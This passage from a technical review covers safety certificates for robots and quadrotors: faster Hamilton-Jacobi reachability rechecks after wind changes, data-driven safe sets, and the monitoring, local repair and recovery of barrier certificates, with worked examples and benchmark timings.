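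If the disturbance ranges grow or the quadrotor gets heavier, the old V is too high, and the update lowers it until it reaches the correct value. If the ranges shrink, the old V is too low and may stay too low. For example, if V starts at 0.2 m in every state, the next state's V is also 0.2 m whatever the thrust, so the update never raises V, even where the correct value is 0.5 m. The researchers found such failures hard to produce in practice.

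The direction of the revision also determines whether the system can use an unfinished calculation. When the wind weakens and the ranges shrink, every intermediate result is conservative and safe to use, although the old certificate would have remained valid anyway. If the wind strengthens and the ranges grow, V is too high until the calculation converges, so an intermediate result may include unsafe states. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) shows that such a result becomes less unsafe with each step, which is not enough for a certificate. The quadrotor therefore has to stay in a smaller region until the recheck is finished.

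In the 2019 tests, starting from the old function sometimes shortened the computation and sometimes lengthened it. In a two-variable model, it cut computing time from 21.4 seconds to 7.7 when the disturbance range grew, but raised it from 6.0 seconds to 11.7 when the range shrank. For the ten-variable quadrotor, it cut the time from 3.7 hours to 2.8 after a 5% increase in mass and a 50% increase in the limit on horizontal wind.

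In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) reduced computation much further by combining three techniques. They split the ten-variable model into two sideways motions with four variables each and a vertical motion with two. Each four-variable part needs about six million grid points. They also started from the old safety function and ran the calculation on a coarse grid before refining it on a fine one. The table gives the time in seconds for a recheck after new wind data, with the split model used in every column.

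| Part of the model | From scratch | From the old function | From the old function, coarse grid first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sideways motion | 5,752 | 659 | 42 |
| Second sideways motion | 5,535 | 667 | 80 |
| Vertical motion | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 11,288 | 1,327 | 123 |

The total time fell from about three hours to two minutes. Splitting the model gives an exact answer only if each part's motion depends on its own variables alone, or if the parts overlap in certain permitted ways. This quadrotor model qualifies because it assumes the quadrotor tilts only slightly. The other two techniques still work for a system that engineers cannot split, but the number of grid points may remain too large.

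"Exact" also means exact only up to numerical error. In the 2019 quadrotor test, the recomputed function differed from the reference by up to 0.189. Because the function's sign decides whether a state counts as safe, a certificate needs a proven limit on this error, and designers should subtract that limit from V.

### Waiting in the smaller region

In the 2021 paper, Herbert and colleagues also simulated the whole sequence. When wind began to blow near the floor, the two-variable quadrotor restricted itself to a smaller region, collected data and updated its certificate. Recalculating the certificate took 0.71 seconds starting from the old function and 2.43 seconds from scratch. The time saved barely shortened the wait, because most of it was spent collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process. The update showed that the wind was pushing the quadrotor up, away from the floor, so it could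 safely descend again. The smaller region had been more restrictive than necessary. At other times, measurement noise made the region shrink when there was no wind.

The ten-variable quadrotor was flying a figure of eight when wind appeared in one corner of the room. Rechecks took 207 seconds on average, longer than in the table because the same computer was also running the simulation. The quadrotor stayed in a smaller region during each recheck. This worked because the wind affected only part of the room. If the wind had exceeded the assumed limit everywhere, no region would have been valid, and a faster recheck could not have restored the guarantee in time. The smaller region must also remain valid until the recheck finishes, so any further change in the wind requires another check.

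If a change affects only a few states, the computer may not need to update the whole grid. Tonkens and colleagues update the safety function locally, and their method adapted to new obstacles and unmodelled wind in tests on real ground robots and quadrotors.

### Safe sets built from data

Fisac and colleagues' method needs a flight model to start from, and its 95% probability applies to one state at a time. In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026), Oh, Kim and colleagues address both limitations. They use a Gaussian process to estimate the system's whole motion from recorded states, actions and velocities. For every state and action, they calculate a range of possible velocities, extending β standard deviations in each direction, and assume the worst velocity in it. They choose β so that, with a chosen probability, every range contains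 the true velocity. The computed safe set then lies inside the true one with at least that probability.

In a simulated system with two state variables, a guarantee with 90% probability required a β of 6.45, or 4.73 if it covered only the grid points. Covering a single state and action would take a β of only about 2.1, so protecting the whole set makes the ranges two to three times as wide. The resulting safe sets contained 63% and 75% of the true one, respectively. An older method, which uses a single limit on how quickly the motion can vary between states, found 51%, even with a limit calculated from the true system.

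In a second test, the new method found 92% of the true safe set when the Gaussian process assumed smooth motion and 57% when it assumed rougher motion. The older method found 11%. Both tests used noise-free measurements. Each safe set came from one fixed batch of data, so the tests did not measure how well the method handles a series of revisions. The guarantee also depends on the Gaussian process's assumptions. For example, a fan that affects the air only below a certain height causes an abrupt change, which a model that assumes smooth motion may miss.

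*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) sets a new limit on the disturbance for each short interval instead of using one fixed worst case. The method relies on an assumption about how fast the disturbance can change, and designers still have to prove that the controller can stay safe as the limits change.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies the reachability game to a learned world model. The model predicts future states in an internal representation, and the second player alters those predictions within a range estimated from data. Designers can therefore use the method when they cannot write down the physics or say what form a disturbance would take. But the range describes errors in that representation, so it is harder to relate to a physical limit such as a maximum wind speed. The players'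 strategies are also learned, so engineers would have to verify the result separately before treating it as a certificate.

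## Barrier certificates that fail after a change: repair and recovery

The safety function V in the previous section takes a long time to compute because it identifies the largest region that the controller can keep safe. A *barrier certificate* can be any function that meets a few conditions, and it may cover a smaller region, so engineers can write one by hand or train a neural network to represent it. When a change breaks the certificate, they can repair it, let the system collect the data it needs to satisfy the certificate again, or rely on a controller that returns the system to the safe region after it leaves.

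### A condition on a single step

A barrier certificate is a function h that assigns a number to each state. It is at least zero in every state where the system may start, and negative in every unsafe state. From any state where h is at least zero, the next state must satisfy

> next h ≥ (1 − a)·h

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, the right-hand side is not negative either, so h never falls below zero and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

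Suppose a robot drives towards a wall, h is its distance from the wall in metres and a is 0.2. At each step, the policy covers 20% of the remaining distance. From 2 m away, the robot moves 0.4 m and h becomes 1.6, the minimum the condition allows. Then the floor gets wet, and the robot slides an extra 0.3 m at each step. From 2 m away, it now ends up at 1.3 m, so the condition fails. The robot is still safe, but if it keeps following the policy, it will hit the wall on the fourth step.

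Some failures are harmless. If the wet floor made each movement 50% longer instead, h would fall from 2 to 1.4. This drop violates the condition when a is 0.2 but satisfies it when a is 0.3, and the same is true at every distance from the wall. Engineers could therefore repair the certificate just by raising a to 0.3.

The policy in this example is fixed, but a *control barrier function* requires only that every state has at least one action that meets the condition. A shield can then let a learning system choose any of those actions.

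A runtime monitor can test the condition by comparing h in successive states. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that needs no model of the dynamics and calculates h once per step, which took 0.42 milliseconds in a robot control task. After an alarm, the system can retrain the barrier, the policy or both on the data it has collected. In one simulated system, 42.88% of runs left the safe region before retraining and 0.04% afterwards. Another system never left its safe region, and its alarms came only from the barrier condition, as in the harmless case above, so only its barrier was retrained. After retraining, neither system raised any alarms from the same starting states. This is good evidence that the new barriers fit those runs, but a certificate would also need a proof for the states the runs did not visit.

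### Repairing the certificate around a new obstacle

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, mentioned in the first section, is designed for new obstacles that stay in place. The certificate fails at a new obstacle because h may be positive in states that are now unsafe. The robot's perception system reports the obstacle, so the method does not search for the failure. It draws a box around the obstacle that, by default, extends twice the obstacle's width beyond it on each side. For an obstacle between 2 and 3 m along a track, the box runs from 0 to 5 m. The old policy and certificate stay unchanged outside the box.

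Inside the box, the method looks for a new certificate in up to three stages:

1. It keeps the policy and changes only the last layer of the neural network that represents h. The output is a weighted sum of the values entering that layer, so finding new weights is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly.
2. If no weights work, it also adjusts the policy inside the box, using the remaining violations as the error to reduce.
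3. If that fails too, it trains a new policy and certificate for the box.

A computer cannot check every point in the box, so the first two stages check a grid and require a margin at each grid point. For example, if every state is within 0.01 of a grid point and h changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, h must exceed its limit by at least 0.05 at each grid point to ensure that it meets the limit everywhere in between.

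The last check covers steps that cross the edge of the box, where the method switches from one certificate to the other. Multiplying a barrier certificate by a positive number leaves it valid, so the method can rescale the new one to pass this check. Suppose a is 0.2, the old h is at most 4 just before the robot enters, and the new h is at least 1.6 just after. The rescaled h must be at least 3.2 on entry, so the scale must be at least 2. If the new h, before rescaling, is at most 1.5 just before the robot leaves and the old h is at least 3 just after, the scale can be at most 2.5. Any scale from 2 to 2.5 therefore passes.

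The researchers tested the method on four simulated control problems, adding five obstacles to each, one at a time. The table gives times in seconds, and the repair times include the final check.

| Problem | Original certificate | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark B1 | 617 | 1,516 | 68 | 14–15 |
| Benchmark B2 | 685 | 1,310 | 50 | 11–54 |
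| Car climbing a hill | 796 | 1,114 | 322 | 28–29 |
| Pendulum | 1,260 | Failed | 932 | 83–86 |

All 20 repairs succeeded. Retraining the whole policy and certificate succeeded in only three of the 20 cases, and the other 17 timed out after two hours. In those three cases, repair was 17.3 times as fast on average, ranging from about 3.5 to 26 times. Later repairs were usually faster because the method started from the certificate for the previous obstacle. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original ones.

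The size of the box affects both how long a repair takes and whether it succeeds. For the pendulum's third obstacle, finding a new local certificate took 14.5 seconds with the default box and 160 seconds with the box scaled up by 20%. With the box scaled down by 40%, the repair failed. The researchers suggest starting with a small box and enlarging it if the repair fails.

They also compared repair with a shield that checked the robot's actions over 200 runs. With three obstacles in benchmark B1, repair took 96 seconds in total and every run succeeded, while the shield took 573 seconds and 97% of runs succeeded. But repair takes all its time at the start. With one obstacle, the shield took about 1.3 seconds per run, so repair saved time only after about 50 runs. For the pendulum, repair saved time only after about 133 runs. A shield may therefore be better for an obstacle that soon moves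 away.

The paper does not specify what controls the robot during the repair, which took between 11 seconds and 15 minutes. The old policy could drive the robot into the obstacle in that time. The robot could stay out of the box, use a shield until the repair is ready, or switch to a backup controller like the one in the guaranteed safe AI proposal. The proof also assumes that the robot starts outside the box, so it may not cover a robot that is already inside when it detects the obstacle.

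The method assumes that the model of the robot's motion is still correct, so it would not repair the certificate for the wet floor. If engineers knew how the robot moved on a wet patch, they might be able to treat the patch like the box, but the experiments did not test this. Otherwise, the robot has to learn how it moves there first.

### Exploring when no action passes

A robot with an uncertain model of its own motion may have no action that it can show to be safe. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) studies this situation for systems that also have no backup controller. It uses a continuous version of the barrier condition, which limits how fast h may fall. As in the previous section, a Gaussian process estimates the effect of each action and the uncertainty of that estimate. An action passes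 if it meets the condition even in the worst case.

Suppose h is 2 and may fall by at most 0.5h per second, so its rate of change must be at least −1. The system estimates that h changes at a rate of 0.5 ± 3 under braking and −0.5 ± 1 under coasting. The worst cases are −2.5 and −1.5, so neither action is guaranteed to meet this limit.

The algorithm then picks the action with the best *optimistic* estimate. It brakes, because braking might raise h by 3.5 per second, whereas coasting could raise it by at most 0.5. If the new measurement confirms the estimate for braking and reduces the uncertainty to 1, the worst case becomes −0.5, and braking passes. If braking works badly, its optimistic estimate falls and the system tries something else.

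This search must end if every state has an action that truly meets the condition with a margin of at least ε. The optimistic estimate for the chosen action is at least as high as the true rate for the best action, so it exceeds the requirement by at least ε. If the chosen action still fails, its worst-case estimate is below the requirement, so the two estimates are more than ε apart and the measurement is informative. If the dynamics are sufficiently smooth, the system can make only a limited number of such measurements before the uncertainty is too small for the estimates to differ by that much.

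The system must also finish the search before h reaches zero. Let M be the fastest that the state can change, L the most that h can change per unit of distance, and N the number of measurements needed. The measurements fit into the available time if the interval between them is

> h / (L·M·N)

For example, if h is 10, L is 1, M is 20 and N is 1,000, the system needs a measurement every 0.5 milliseconds. If h is only 1 when the certificate fails, it needs one every 0.05 milliseconds. Under the theorem, a system that samples at the required rate has at least a chosen probability of finding a passing action before reaching the edge of the safe set and staying safe from then on.

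Capone and colleagues describe this as the first algorithm to guarantee safety through online learning without a prior model or a backup controller. The claim holds under the theorem's assumptions, but the safety guarantee is weaker while no action passes. During that time, the system cannot prove that its current action will keep h from falling too fast, and h may fall. The theorem guarantees only that the learning will finish in time, so in effect a second certificate, based on the time available, temporarily replaces the first.

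To use that second certificate, designers must already have a valid control barrier function for dynamics they do not know, values for L, M and ε, and a limit on how complex the dynamics can be. The dynamics must also stay the same during the search, so after an abrupt change the system would have to discard its old measurements, and the interval would depend on how much room it had left. The researchers show that designers can obtain the margin ε by moving the edge of the safe set outwards, but only if states slightly beyond the original edge are not catastrophic.

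The theorem's value for N can be very cautious, so the researchers used a fixed interval of 0.00001 seconds in their simulations. A car with cruise control, which had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead, often had no action that passed the test at first. It had one after about 6 seconds, and h stayed above zero throughout the 100-second simulation. A quadrotor had one after about 2 seconds. At this interval, a real system might have to measure its motion, update the model and choose an action 100,000 times a second, and it could not pause to compute as a simulation can.

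In 100 simulations from different starting states with slower sampling, some runs left the safe set, though fewer than when the system chose its actions at random. The method therefore needs fast enough sampling in practice, even if the rate the theorem requires is higher than necessary.

### Returning after a violation

If the system leaves the safe set, the barrier condition can also help it return. Suppose h is −1 and a is 0.1. The condition requires the next h to be at least −0.9, then −0.81, and so on. After 44 steps, h is at least −0.01, and the bound keeps approaching zero without reaching it. If the condition instead requires the next h to be at least (1 − a)·h + 0.03, the system is back in the safe set within 14 steps.

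*Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* (Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses this property for robots whose dynamics change unexpectedly. Such a robot may leave the safe set, and the aim is to bring it back while it learns the new dynamics. At each step, the robot chooses an action that meets the condition with a small margin according to its current model, then corrects the model using the observed result. The margin allows for small prediction errors. In the worst case, these errors use up the margin, and the robot still returns to the safe set, but more slowly.

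The proof combines the robot's position with the error in its model. It adds the depth of the violation, meaning how far h is below zero, to a multiple of the squared model error, and shows that this total never increases. A robot with an inaccurate model can therefore go further outside the safe set, but only while the model improves. The result depends mainly on three assumptions:

- Some action always meets the condition according to the current model.
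- Every correction brings the model closer to all the parameter values that fit the latest observation.
- At least one set of parameter values fits all the observations.

The first assumption excludes the situation that Capone and colleagues study, in which no action passes. The third in effect requires the dynamics to settle after the change. The researchers leave continually changing dynamics to future work. To prove that the robot returns, they must also assume that each observation reveals a model error until the robot recovers. Without this assumption, the theorem shows only that a small violation with a small model error stays small.

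In a simulation, a quadrotor had to keep its vertical position between −3 and 3. After 20 seconds, the researchers made its thrust five times as strong. The quadrotor returned to the permitted range and its model converged to the new dynamics. A version that learned with a Gaussian process approached the safe set more slowly.

Ohnishi and colleagues then tested a real brushbot, a small robot that moves on two vibrating brushes. Its motion depends on the condition of the brushes and the floor, and they had neither a simulator nor any initial data. The robot explored at random for 300 seconds and had to stay inside a square. It crossed the boundary several times but came back before it had gone far. When it got stuck near the edge, the software broke the barrier condition to turn it around. The test shows that recovery can work on hardware with complicated dynamics, but in a setting where crossing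 the boundary did no harm.

Returning to the safe set is a much weaker guarantee than never leaving it, because some harm happens at the moment of crossing. For example, backing a car away from a wall does not undo the collision. Designers can place the zero line of h some distance before the wall, so that a small violation uses up only part of this buffer. To choose the buffer, they need a limit on how far h can fall below zero, which the proof provides only if they know how large the model error can be after the change.

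### Gathering data without a certificate

Capone and colleagues acknowledge that their rule puts exploration ahead of safety while no action passes. A more cautious rule would choose the action with the best worst case. In the earlier example, that action is coasting, because h could then fall by at most 1.5 per second instead of 2.5.

Suppose coasting actually lowers h by 0.5 per second. Once the system has measured this accurately, coasting passes as long as h is at least 1. Below 1 it fails, and the system has still not tested whether its brakes work. Delaying that test makes it more dangerous, because if braking turned out to lower h by 2.5 per second, the system would have 0.4 seconds to correct the mistake, compared with 0.8 if it had tried the brakes at the start.

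But coasting also gives the system 2 seconds before h falls from 2 to 1. If a backup controller can take over or a recheck can finish in that time, the system may not need to test the brakes without a certificate. The quadrotor that retreated from the fan had such an option in its smaller region. Exploration makes more sense for a system with no such region, especially if waiting brings it closer to harm.

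The choice also depends on whether the assumptions behind the search are credible. Exploring has its own guarantee if the designers can justify the limits on speed and complexity, and if the sensors and computer are fast enough. Otherwise, neither an optimistic action nor a cautious one that has not passed the test has a guarantee.

Some systems, such as Parsi and colleagues' predictive controller, can gather the data earlier, while they still have a certificate. A car could test its brakes regularly while it still has plenty of room to stop. This would reveal gradual wear before the certificate failed, but a sudden brake failure between tests could still leave the car with no action that passes the certificate's check.
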